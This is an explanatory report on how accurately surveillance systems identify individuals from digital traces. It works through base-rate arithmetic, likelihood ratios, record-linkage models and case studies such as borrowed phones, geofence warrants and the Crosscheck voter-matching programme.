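# How reliably can individuals be identified for action from their digital traces?

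## How people are picked from data trails and how the errors are counted

Police forces, border agencies, armies and companies use software to pick out individuals from their digital traces. A digital trace is a record that someone leaves by using a device or service, such as a call record, a location reading, an airline booking, a social media post or an account login. Many traces are metadata, which describe a communication (who contacted whom, when, from where and on which device) but don't include its content. Agencies use traces to decide whom to investigate, whom to refuse at a border, whom to deport and, in some wars, whom to kill. These decisions can be wrong because the trace came from someone else, or because it came from the right person but meant nothing.

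### From a trace to an action

An agency moves from a trace to an action in three steps. It attributes the trace to a person, then scores that person or compares them with a list. Finally, somebody acts on the resulting flag, which marks the person for a closer look or harsher action.

Attribution usually relies on a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or a SIM card that an agency searches by and treats as standing for a person. When the data come from several databases, someone must also work out which records describe the same individual, which specialists call entity resolution or record linkage. The US National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to the council's report on privacy and counterterrorism, gives mundane reasons why this fails. Some people share a Social Security number with a stranger, clerks misspell names, people marry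 and move house, and a name plus a birth date can fit more than one person. A misdialled number might also make the caller a person of interest.

Scoring can be as simple as checking a name against a police list, or it can use a statistical model that ranks millions of people. Most such models only produce a ranking, so a human has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. The National Research Council presumed this choice would depend on the resources available for investigating cases.

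European air travel has all three steps. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) describes how airlines send booking records to a national passenger information unit. The unit compares them with police and border databases, or tests them against criteria it has set in advance. A person must check every positive result before the unit passes it to the police, customs or the border guard.

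An early mistake can carry through every later step. Suppose a woman lends her phone to her brother for a week, and he takes it to another town and calls a man whom the police are watching. Detectives find the number in the man's call records and ask the phone company who holds the contract. The company gives them the sister's name, and this is the attribution error. The scoring software then combines three facts about the phone: it called a suspect, spent two nights near his flat, and went silent on the evening of a burglary. All three are true of the phone, and the software makes no mistake with them. An officer then opens a file in which all the entries agree and goes to the sister's door.

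The scoring and the review were both unlikely to catch the error, because both started from the name. More phone records would have made things worse. Fifty location readings from one handset agree with one another whoever is carrying it, so they make the file look stronger without showing who held the phone. Only evidence from outside the phone, such as a work rota or a card payment in her home town, could have shown that she wasn't carrying it. The mistake also counts as two errors, because the sister comes under suspicion and the brother, who made the calls, does not.

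Something similar may have happened to Jorge Molina, whom police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested in December 2018 for a murder nine months earlier. According to ABC15's *Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest*, detectives had served Google with a geofence warrant, a demand for information on devices that passed through an area, and Molina's account was one of four at the scene. They also had video of a white Honda Civic like his, but neither the number plate nor the driver was clear. He spent six days in custody, while friends and relatives gave the police messages and Uber receipts that placed him elsewhere. Molina says he later learned that Google's data had put him in two places that night because his account was open on both his own phone and somebody else's. But 12 News reported that, although his lawyer said he had sometimes signed in on other people's phones, it was uncertain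 whether that explained the night of the shooting.

The car may not have been independent support for the location data. The police later said they had probable cause to arrest the former boyfriend of Molina's mother, a man who, Molina says, used to take the car without permission. If that man also had the device with Molina's login, both clues came from him.

The American military follows the same chain in war and calls it "find, fix, finish". A former drone operator told The Intercept (2014) that in Yemen the lock on a mobile phone was the "find", aerial imagery the "fix" and the strike the "finish". He said some targets lent their phones to friends, spouses and children without knowing that anyone was tracking them. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," he said. He spoke anonymously and gave no count of such mistakes, so his account describes how they can happen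 but not how often they do.

### Following a suspect and scanning a population

Agencies search digital traces in two ways, which Jonas and Harper (2006) call subject-based and pattern-based in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Harper was a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A subject-based search starts with a known person or thing and follows its links to other people and things. A pattern-based search looks through a large population for people whose records fit a profile.

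Jonas and Harper use the attack of September 11, 2001 as their example of following links. By late August the FBI was looking for two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, by name. The two had lived together in San Diego and held California driving licences in their true names. Al-Hazmi had booked tickets with the same address and Visa card as another hijacker, and other members of the group shared phone numbers and a frequent flyer number. Jonas and Harper argue that an investigator who started from the two names could have found much of the network through ordinary records, though they concede that this is hindsight.

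Jonas and Harper's example of picking people by pattern is the case of Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. In the days after the September 11 attacks, Asher used his computers to search for people in America with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists. His list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats included five of the nineteen hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that he made the list after the attacks, when everyone knew who the attackers were and how they had operated.

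The National Research Council reached a similar judgement. It thought subject-based techniques were certain to be very useful, but expected little from pattern searches that have neither a known starting point nor past examples to learn from. Ordinary people often do unusual things, such as travelling somewhere new, withdrawing more cash than usual or ringing someone for the first time.

Searches for known suspects and scans of a whole population can overlap. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 report on its data mining omitted Secure Flight, the programme that checks airline passengers against watch lists. According to a National Academies Press volume, the department left it out because such searches begin with a known name. But the programme compares those names with the names of the entire travelling public, so the error calculations for scanning a population still apply. Any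 passenger who shares a name with someone on the list risks a mistaken match, and one of the programme's aims was to provide a redress process for passengers it had misidentified as threats.

### Four outcomes

That arithmetic starts from four possible outcomes. A flagged person is either a real target or not, and so is a person who isn't flagged. The table gives the counts for a standard example from *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* (passenger name records), by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works. A city of one million people contains 100 terrorists. A surveillance system flags 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else.

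| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 (true flags) | 9,999 (false flags) | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 (miss) | 989,901 (rightly left alone) | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population who are targets, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Sensitivity is the share of targets the system flags, 99 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets it flags, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets, 99 out of 10,098, and is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to act on a flag. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are calculated from the columns of the table, and precision from the top row.

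Bayes's rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, leads from the columns to the row. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen person is a target and gets a flag is s·π. The chance that the person is not a target and gets a flag all the same is f·(1 − π). Those are the only two ways to get a flag, so the chance that a flagged person is a target is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

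precision = s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies the same formula to systems that screen whole populations. With the city's figures, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.0001 divided by (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), which is 0.0098, so one in 102 flagged people is a terrorist.

### Why "99% accurate" misleads

The city's system is "99% accurate" in three senses. It flags 99% of the terrorists, leaves alone 99% of the innocent, and classifies 99% of the million people correctly. None of these is the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist, although most people take the phrase to mean that. The overall share of correct classifications is the least informative of the three when targets are rare. A system that never flagged anybody would classify 999,900 of the million people correctly, making it 99.99% accurate by that measure.

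The same system's precision changes with the share of targets in the population it screens. Jonas and Harper describe a medical test with the same error rates for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Among 300 million people, it would find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a needless biopsy, a precision of about 9%. Precision rises to 50% when one person in a hundred is a target, and reaches 99% only when half are. This is the main argument for following suspects, since a known plotter's contacts are far likelier to be involved than people chosen at random. But a plotter's relatives and neighbours also have innocent reasons to share many of his places and phone contacts, so a system that counts such links as suspicious will have a higher false positive rate among them than in the city at large.

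A small error rate still produces many errors when a large population is screened. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that passenger screening in the EU would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year, assuming 99.9% accuracy.

Pollanen notes that stricter criteria reduce false flags but usually miss more targets. If a higher threshold cut the system's false positive rate in the city tenfold, to 0.1%, and its sensitivity to 80%, it would flag 80 terrorists and about 1,000 other people. Precision would rise to about 7%, but 20 terrorists would escape instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a flag leads to a second look at a file or a missile strike, since a mistaken strike does far more harm.

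Writers often mix up the denominators when they publish error rates. Jonas and Harper write that Asher's list had a false positive rate of more than 99%, because 1,195 of its 1,200 names were not hijackers. In the terms used here, that figure describes the list's precision, which was about 0.4%. The false positive rate was about one in 250,000, because Asher was searching a country of nearly 300 million people, and sensitivity was 5 out of 19. Both the 99% and the one-in-250,000 figures describe the list correctly, so a salesman could quote the lower one and a critic the higher.

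The error count also depends on who counts as a target. Wernick and colleagues observe that the EU's Court of Justice did not define "true positive" in its ruling on passenger screening. A traveller may be correctly matched to a person named in a police database yet have no connection with terrorism or serious crime. That match is a success if the agency counts correct matches, but a false positive if it counts only people involved in such crimes.

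### What each kind of evidence can settle

Measuring these quantities requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who really is a target. This is easy to get for a baggage scanner, because an inspector can open the bag. For terrorism, the National Research Council knew of no data set in 2008 that included both terrorists and other people, correctly labelled. It also noted that missed targets are harder to count than false alarms. Investigators can estimate precision by following up a sample of flagged people and finding out how many were of interest, but the missed targets are among the people nobody investigated. In the example city, a random check of 10,000 unflagged residents would have about a 1% chance of including the one terrorist the system missed.

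The evidence therefore comes from several sources. Probability theory can show what precision would follow from given error rates, and how low those rates would have to be for rare targets, but it cannot supply the error rates of any real system. Experiments in which the researchers already know which records or accounts belong to the same person can measure how accurate attribution is. The most direct evidence on scoring comes from government programmes that flagged people by matching databases and later checked what happened to them. Official reviewers with access to secret files can establish whether leads from phone and travel data were new and whether they led to any results. Field evaluations compare places or periods with and without a system to test whether using it changed anything, such as the level of violence.

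Lethal targeting is the hardest use to check, so leaked documents and insider testimony are often the only way to learn what rules operators followed, but they seldom yield an error rate. European law relies on human review as a safeguard, and experiments test it by measuring whether reviewers overrule wrong flags. Deliberate manipulation has to be studied separately, because error rates measured under ordinary conditions do not predict what happens when a target hides or when someone frames an innocent person by making them look like a target.

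## What probability theory says about finding rare people

Computer security specialists faced the problem of rare targets some years before it entered the debate about terrorism. They were building software that reads a network's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asked how often such an alarm would be real. He began with a medical test that has the same error rates and base rate as the example city, and likewise found that about 1% of positive results would be correct.

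Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs about 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. Software that catches both attacks and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about three alarms a day, two of them real, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is about 66%. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms along with the two real ones, and precision drops to 2%. Missed attacks affect precision much less. Software that catches only 70% of attacks but keeps the lower false alarm rate has a precision of 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in how well such a system can perform.

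In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that flagged whatever looked unusual did badly, while some that looked for known kinds of attack nearly met the requirement. Research on operators of industrial plants, such as power stations and paper mills, also suggested to him that most would stop trusting an alarm completely by the time half its warnings were false. The weak point in his argument was the base rate, since his figure of two attacks a day was a guess, and he called his probabilities subjective.

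Jonas and Harper made the same argument about terrorism in 2006, citing the law professor Jeffrey Rosen rather than Axelsson. Rosen had imagined a 99% accurate system searching nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers of September 11. It would flag about three million people, or roughly 160,000 for each hijacker. Rosen assumed the 99% figure, and a more accurate system would flag fewer people, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why nobody could build one.

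Jonas and Harper argue that there are too few examples of terrorism to learn from. Companies that look for credit card fraud can train their models on thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and each is different. Without examples, an agency can only look for unusual behaviour, as Axelsson's worst detectors did, and terrorists can avoid detection by acting normally. The argument depends mostly on this claim about the available data. If attackers did share some rare and recognisable preparation, the calculation would give a different result.

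### How strong a signal has to be

Odds show how much a system has to achieve. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. In this form, Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

odds that a flagged person is a target = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

The likelihood ratio, s/f, is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more likely the system is to flag a target than a non-target. The odds that a person is a target before being flagged are π/(1 − π). In the example city, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99, and the odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the flag, 1 to 101, which is the same probability of one in 102 as before.

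Precision of 50% means that the odds of a flag being correct are 1, so reaching it requires a likelihood ratio of at least (1 − π)/π. Precision of 90% requires a ratio nine times as large. The last column of the table shows the highest false positive rate that allows 50% precision if the system flags every target.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for 50% precision | Likelihood ratio for 90% precision | Highest false positive rate for 50% precision |
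|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 171 | 5.3% |
| 3% | 32 | 291 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% (the example city) | 9,999 | 89,991 | 0.01% |
| 19 in 300 million | 15.8 million | 142 million | 1 in 15.8 million |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this requirement to the risk scores, based largely on criminal records, that American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested again for a violent felony before trial, so a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

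The requirement follows from algebra, so only the estimate of 2 to 6 could be wrong. For his example, Pollanen used public data on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a tool called COMPAS had scored. It had flagged 39.6% of those who went on to commit violent offences and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3. Precision, the share of flagged people who went on to commit such offences, was as high as 47% because the data defined violence broadly and 17.3% of defendants met the definition. With the same ratio and a narrower definition that only 3% met, precision would be 12%. This projection assumes that the tool separates people equally well under the narrower definition, which one county's data can't show. Reviews of other tools point the same way, though they usually report how well a tool ranks people and leave out the precision of its flags.

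A vendor might respond by recalibrating the scores, so that defendants once rated 40% likely to offend are now rated 10%. The stated risks become more accurate, but the ranking of defendants doesn't change. An equivalent threshold therefore flags the same people, with the same sensitivity, false positive rate and ratio between them. Raising the threshold can improve the ratio. But Pollanen argues that, at a base rate of 3%, the widely used Public Safety Assessment could make half its flags correct only with a threshold so high that it would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

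Some kinds of evidence easily meet the requirement. Pollanen's 2025 paper on surveillance puts the chance that a stranger's DNA profile matches by coincidence at about one in a trillion. Even if the culprit could be any of a million people, a match gives odds of about a million to one that the matched person is the culprit. That calculation leaves out laboratory mix-ups, which are far more likely than a coincidental match. An exact match on a phone number has a similar weakness, because coincidental matches are rare but people lend their phones.

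All these calculations treat the base rate as known. Judges detain some of the most dangerous defendants, so nobody sees what they would have done if released, and the true rate of violence may be above 3%. Pollanen answers that even a rate of 6% would only lower the required likelihood ratio from 32 to about 16. For terrorism the uncertainty is much greater. If the example city had 1,000 terrorists instead of 100, precision would be 9%, and with ten it would be 0.1%. When targets are this rare, a tenfold mistake about their number causes a roughly tenfold mistake in precision. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the number of terrorists, so testers could in principle measure it without knowing that number, provided they had some known targets to test on.

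### Fifteen coincidences out of a thousand

One way to get a strong signal is to require many weak ones together, since it seems that few innocent people would match 15 separate grounds for suspicion. Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, tested this intuition in his 2025 paper with a system that checks everyone against 1,000 indicators, such as whether a phone was ever near a particular crime scene. Each indicator has a 0.005 chance of matching an innocent person, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

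Suppose first that an analyst names the 15 indicators in advance. The chance that an innocent person matches them all is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3×10⁻³⁵, so almost certainly no innocent person would match even if the system screened the whole world.

But the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000 indicators, and there are about 6.9×10³² ways to choose them. Multiplying this by 3×10⁻³⁵, the chance of matching a particular 15, gives 0.021. For exactly 15 matches, the other 985 indicators must all fail to match, which has a chance of 0.0072. Multiplying 0.021 by 0.0072 gives about 0.00015, or 150 people in a million. Including people with more than 15 matches brings the total to about 216. Pollanen gets 226 because he uses the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events.

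With 1,000 indicators that each match 0.5% of innocent people, the average innocent person matches five. The flagged people match 15, only three times the average. In a million people, a couple of hundred will match that many by chance.

Pollanen calls a system unreliable if it is likely to flag even one innocent person, and this one is sure to do so. The standard is severe, because the system fails it even with a false positive rate of 226 in a million, which is 44 times lower than the 1% in the example city. If the city's 100 terrorists all matched at least 15 indicators, 31% of the people flagged would be terrorists, and if there were only ten terrorists, 4% would be. Nobody knows whether terrorists would match that many indicators, because Pollanen models only innocent people.

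The result also depends heavily on the threshold and the amount of data. Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would cut false flags to fewer than one per million people. Doubling the indicators to 2,000 while keeping the threshold at 15 would raise false flags to about 83,000 per million, because the average person would then match ten indicators. Pollanen argues that every such system has a limited life because the number of indicators keeps growing. In his example of a border system, the number of indicators grows by 50% a year, and the average traveller reaches the threshold after about four years.

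He also says that adjusting the threshold can't prevent this. But by his own formula for independent indicators, an agency that doubled the threshold to 30 when the data doubled would again have fewer than one false flag in a million people, though it might miss more targets.

Dependence between indicators does more harm. Suppose the 1,000 indicators are phone masts, grouped in fives along 200 roads, so that anyone who passes one mast in a group passes all five. The average person still matches five indicators, but a person now reaches 15 by travelling just three of the roads, and about 8% of innocent people do that by chance. False flags rise from about 226 to about 80,000 per million. To return to the old rate, the agency would have to raise the threshold above 30.

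It is uncertain how far real data behave like this. Pollanen estimates that tracking people across 10,000 map squares in a city might amount to only 64 independent observations, but he calls the method a rule of thumb. He also built a mock screening system from US census records of 30,162 people, using 15 ordinary facts such as being married, self-employed or foreign-born. At a threshold of six matches, it flagged 5.9% of them, while the Poisson formula predicted 3.7%. At eight, it flagged slightly fewer than predicted. This comparison probably understates the effect of dependence, because the formula is meant for rare matches and nearly half the people were married.

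The model also treats all indicators alike. Pollanen shows that they needn't be equally likely to match, as long as each match is rare, because the number of false flags depends almost entirely on the sum of their probabilities. Counting every match as one point is a bigger simplification, because it makes a trip through a busy station as suspicious as an order for bomb ingredients. When indicators are independent, the best score adds up the logarithm of each one's likelihood ratio, so strong evidence counts for more. A system that weighted its evidence this way could do much better than Pollanen's counting rule, but estimating the weights requires past cases, and Jonas and Harper point out that there are few for terrorism.

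People also differ in how much data agencies hold about them. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, under a system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. Each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching a resident of the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance of matching a resident of the second, which is more heavily watched. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so four times the exposure produces about 23 times as many false flags.

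Heavier policing also lowers precision. In the 2026 paper, Pollanen imagines two groups with the same 3% rate of violence. Each of ten risk factors appears on the records of 35% of harmless people in one group, because it is policed more heavily, and 15% in the other. Precision is 11% in the heavily policed group and 64% in the other. A higher threshold for the heavily policed group would reduce its false flags but miss more of its dangerous members.

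### How to spread the checks

An agency with a profile still has to decide how many of its checks to use on the people who fit it. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that checking people in proportion to their risk is a poor choice when the same people come back and the staff keep no record of whom they have cleared, as at an airport.

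Suppose one person in a population is a wrongdoer, and person j has probability pⱼ of being that person. If each check falls on person j with probability qⱼ, it takes 1/qⱼ checks on average to reach them, so the expected number of checks is the sum of pⱼ/qⱼ over everybody. Checking everyone with equal probability gives a total of N, the size of the population. Checking people in proportion to their risk makes every term equal to 1, so the total is again N and the profiling saves no checks on average. Staff find a high-risk wrongdoer sooner, but they keep stopping the same innocent people who fit the profile, and they take far longer to reach a wrongdoer who doesn't fit it.

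The sum is smallest when qⱼ is proportional to the square root of pⱼ. Someone nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer should get three times as many checks. If a check can miss the wrongdoer, the best rule divides each person's risk by the chance that a check would recognise them, then takes the square root. This moves some checks towards people who are harder to recognise.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 people, 100 of whom fit a profile. In the middle column, the profile is right, and each of the 100 is nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer as each of the other 900. In the last column, the agency believes this, but people who fit the profile are no more likely than the others to be the wrongdoer.

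| Method | Average checks needed, profile right | Average checks needed, profile worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no memory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk, no memory | 1,000 | 1,640 |
| Square root of risk, no memory | 800 | 1,120 |
| Everyone once, in random order | 500 | 500 |
| Everyone once, highest risk first | 300 | 500 |

Some accounts of this work overstate its findings. The headline of Schneier's *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (2009) holds for checks in proportion to risk but not for the square-root rule, which beats random checks if the probabilities are right. Scientific American's *Face Value* reports Press's more careful view that a weaker form of profiling would work better. A worthless profile also hurts the search far less under the square-root rule than under proportional checks.

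In this example, remembering whom the agency has already checked helps more than the profile. Software that scores a database can go through every record once, so Press's result applies much more to checkpoints and repeated street stops than to computer searches. Even for checkpoints, Press assumes that one proper check is enough to tell whether someone is the person sought. An airport search can show whether someone is carrying a weapon, but not whether they are planning an attack.

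### Triage and a second test

Defenders of screening can reply that a flag only determines where to look first, and that 1% precision is good enough for that purpose. In the example city, the 10,098 flagged people include 99 of the 100 terrorists, while the same number of residents chosen at random would include about one. At ten minutes a file, one clerk could read all 10,098 files in about a year. A check is worthwhile if the benefit of finding one terrorist outweighs the harm and expense of about 101 needless checks. Reading a file easily meets this condition, but a long detention cannot be justified this way.

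*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* supports this reply for police frisks, which show at once whether someone is carrying a weapon. It found that officers frisked even the people least likely to carry a weapon more than 40% of the time. They could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by frisking only the people likely to carry one. But a clerk may spend ten minutes on a terrorist's file and find nothing, and must then either clear the terrorist or send thousands of innocent people whose files also show nothing on to a more expensive and intrusive check.

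Triage also works only if someone keeps taking the flags seriously. Axelsson expected a security officer with only a hundred alarms a day to stop caring. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to address the same difficulty, since acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

Hank Asher's list looks remarkable as triage, although Jonas and Harper use it to show how badly pattern searches work. Five of its 1,200 names were hijackers, a share about 66,000 times that in the whole population. Hindsight makes that figure a poor guide to how the method would do against the next attack.

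An agency that uses triage also has to set its threshold for the right population. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a study of forensic evidence, argues that the most useful threshold depends on how many of the people examined are guilty. A threshold that works well for a detective's ten suspects will be far too low for a million residents. The study cites the legal scholar E.K. Cheng, who argues that courts must keep the risk of convicting an innocent person low as well as maximise overall benefit. On that view, no amount of benefit from triage would justify punishing people because of a flag alone.

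Another reply is to test the flagged people again. Suppose the city runs a second test with the same error rates on its 10,098 flagged residents. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it flags 98 of the 99 terrorists and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people, so precision rises from 1% to about 50%. The second test's likelihood ratio of 99 raises the odds that a flagged person is a terrorist from 1 to 101 to about 1 to 1. A third independent test would bring precision to about 99%.

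This result depends on the two tests making independent errors. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false flags, about 5,000 innocent people remain alongside the 98 terrorists, and precision is only about 2%. If it repeats a tenth of them, precision is still only 9%. In both cases the second test flags 99% of terrorists and 1% of all innocent residents, so no one could detect the overlap from its published error rates.

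Tests that use the same data are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, as call records and location readings from the borrowed phone would. A human reviewer who reads only the file that led to the flag is likely to repeat them too.

When an agency repeats a screening every year, independence also affects how many different people it wrongly flags. If the errors are independent from one year to the next, the system will flag about 10% of the city's innocent residents at least once within ten years. If the errors come from something lasting, such as a shared name or a job that involves unusual travel, the system will flag the same 9,999 people every time.

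## Experiments on linking records and online accounts to the right person

Shared names are a lasting cause of error, and researchers can measure how often they mislead a matching program. The researchers first establish the correct matches from sources such as voter lists that include part of an identity number, or online accounts whose owners once posted their real names. They then hide these answers from the program, let it match the records and count how many it gets right.

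### How software links two records

Entity resolution usually takes five steps. The software first cleans the records, for example by putting all dates into one format. It then chooses which pairs to compare, a step called blocking. A file of a million records contains about 500 billion pairs, so a program might compare only records that share a birth year and the first letter of the surname. If a clerk mistypes someone's birth year, that person's records land in different blocks and no later step can match them. The software then scores each remaining pair, accepts those above a threshold and groups them into clusters, each representing one person.

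Most scoring still follows a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It gives each field, such as surname or birth year, two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because clerks make typing errors and people move house. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people, which is about one in twelve for month of birth.

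The likelihood ratio for a match is m/u when a field agrees and (1 − m)/(1 − u) when it disagrees. A field's weight is the base-2 logarithm of its ratio, and a pair's score is the sum of the weights.

Suppose the police are looking for Daniel Harris of Leeds, born on 12 March 1984, and an airline has a booking from a Daniel Harris of Leeds, born on 21 March 1984. The probabilities in the table are invented.

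| Field | Result | m | u | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 | +8.9 |
| First name | agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 |
| Birth year | agrees | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 | +5.6 |
| Birth day and month | disagrees | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.05 | −4.3 |
| Town | agrees | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | +4.0 |
| Total | | | | 1.7 million | +20.7 |

This pattern is about 1.7 million times as common among pairs of records for one person as among pairs for two people. But if the wanted man is one of two million passengers in the airline's file, the odds that any given booking is his are 1 to two million before the comparison and 0.84 to 1 after it, a probability of 46%. If the full birth dates had matched, the odds would have been about 5,300 to 1. A clerk typing 21 for 12 would be enough to cause this difference, because the simple version of the model treats such a slip like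 any other disagreement.

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The software links pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a clerk examines the rest. According to the review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), they proved that no other rule with the same error rates sends fewer pairs to the clerk. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, and the usual version of the model also assumes that fields agree or disagree independently. Relatives often share both a surname and a town, which breaks the independence assumption. According to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), choosing the thresholds is subjective and often relies on people reviewing sample pairs.

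Agencies seldom have a set of known matches from which to calculate m and u. The software starts with a guess about which pairs match, calculates the probabilities from it, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This works best when the two files have many people in common. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) cites tests in which errors rose as the overlap between files fell from 50% to 20%. The overlap in its own study of American voters was below 1%. A watch list and a passenger file would also have very little overlap.

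### Common names and merged people

The surname weight in the example is based on the average chance that two random records share a surname, about 1 in 500. That average covers both common surnames like Smith and surnames that only a few families have. If one person in 100 had the wanted man's surname, agreement on it would have a ratio of 95 instead of 475, and the chance that the booking was his would fall from 46% to 14%. If only one person in 100,000 had it, the chance would be above 99%.

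The same is true of first names. Goel and colleagues counted 1,669,641 voters called Michael and 7,084 called Madeleine, so agreement on Madeleine is about 236 times stronger evidence than agreement on Michael. They write that most linkage models ignore this because the models measure how closely two fields match without using what the fields contain.

When software clusters linked records, one false link can merge two people into one identity. Suppose a database holds three records of one man and two of another, and the software has correctly linked each man's records. There are six ways to pair a record of the first man with a record of the second, and a false link in any of those pairs would merge the two men. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of a false link, the chance of a merger is about 0.6%. With 20 records for each man, there are 400 pairs and the chance is 33%. This calculation exaggerates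 the risk because it assumes that the errors are independent, and a careful program would require more than one link before joining two groups. But collecting more records on everyone still gives the software more opportunities to merge different people.

The original Fellegi–Sunter model makes this worse because it classifies each pair of records separately, so it often links several records in one file to a single record in the other. Analysts can require one-to-one matches if each file lists each person only once. That works for electoral rolls but not for phone calls or bookings, where the same person appears many times.

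Merging two records can also cause other records to be merged. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that combines 293 sanctions lists, registers of politicians and similar sources. When an analyst decides that two records describe the same politician, the software automatically merges the records of the offices that politician held. Such mergers account for a third of the 755,540 pairs in the published dataset.

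### Matching voters by name and birthday

Interstate Crosscheck was a group of American states that compared their voter lists to find people registered in two places. It flagged any two registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

Goel and colleagues first worked out how many such pairs would arise by chance. Suppose 200 men named Robert Smith were born in 1970. They form 19,900 pairs, and two random birthdays coincide about once in 365 times, so about 55 pairs should share a full date of birth. If a voter file contained 56 matching pairs of votes, the best estimate would be one or two double votes, and nobody could tell from the file which pairs they were. The general formula is

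double votes = (M − E) / (1 − c)

where M is the number of matching pairs in the file, E is the number expected by chance, and c is the chance that two birthdays coincide.

They made this calculation for every combination of first name, last name and birth year, and allowed for the uneven spread of birthdays. For instance, fewer people are born at weekends, and women called June are often born in June. An earlier method would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same records, roughly ten times their estimate. Its main fault was that it ignored changes in the popularity of first names, which make people with the same name more likely to be the same age.

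A study of 104 million records of votes cast in 2012 found 763,133 matching pairs. It estimated that about 21,700 of these were double votes and that the other 97% were different people. Nationally, that would be about one double vote for every 4,000 voters, and even this was probably too high. If officials had wrongly marked 1.3% of registrations as having voted, those errors would explain nearly all of the apparent double votes. A check of Philadelphia's paper records found that the rate of such errors was about 1%.

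A correct link can still lead to a false accusation. A television station reported that Charles Jeter, a state representative in North Carolina, had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina by mistake. The registration was his, just as the sister's phone contract was hers, but someone else had left the trace.

Iowa gave the researchers its 2012 Crosscheck list of 100,140 pairs of records, showing whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers matched. Two different people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so the digits are a good test of identity. Both states had them for 34,900 of the pairs.

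| Who voted in 2012 | Same digits (same person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Of the pairs that agreed exactly on name and birth date, 74% were the same person registered twice, and the rest were two different people. The match had a precision of only 0.5% for finding people who had voted twice, because only seven of the 1,483 pairs with two votes had the same digits.

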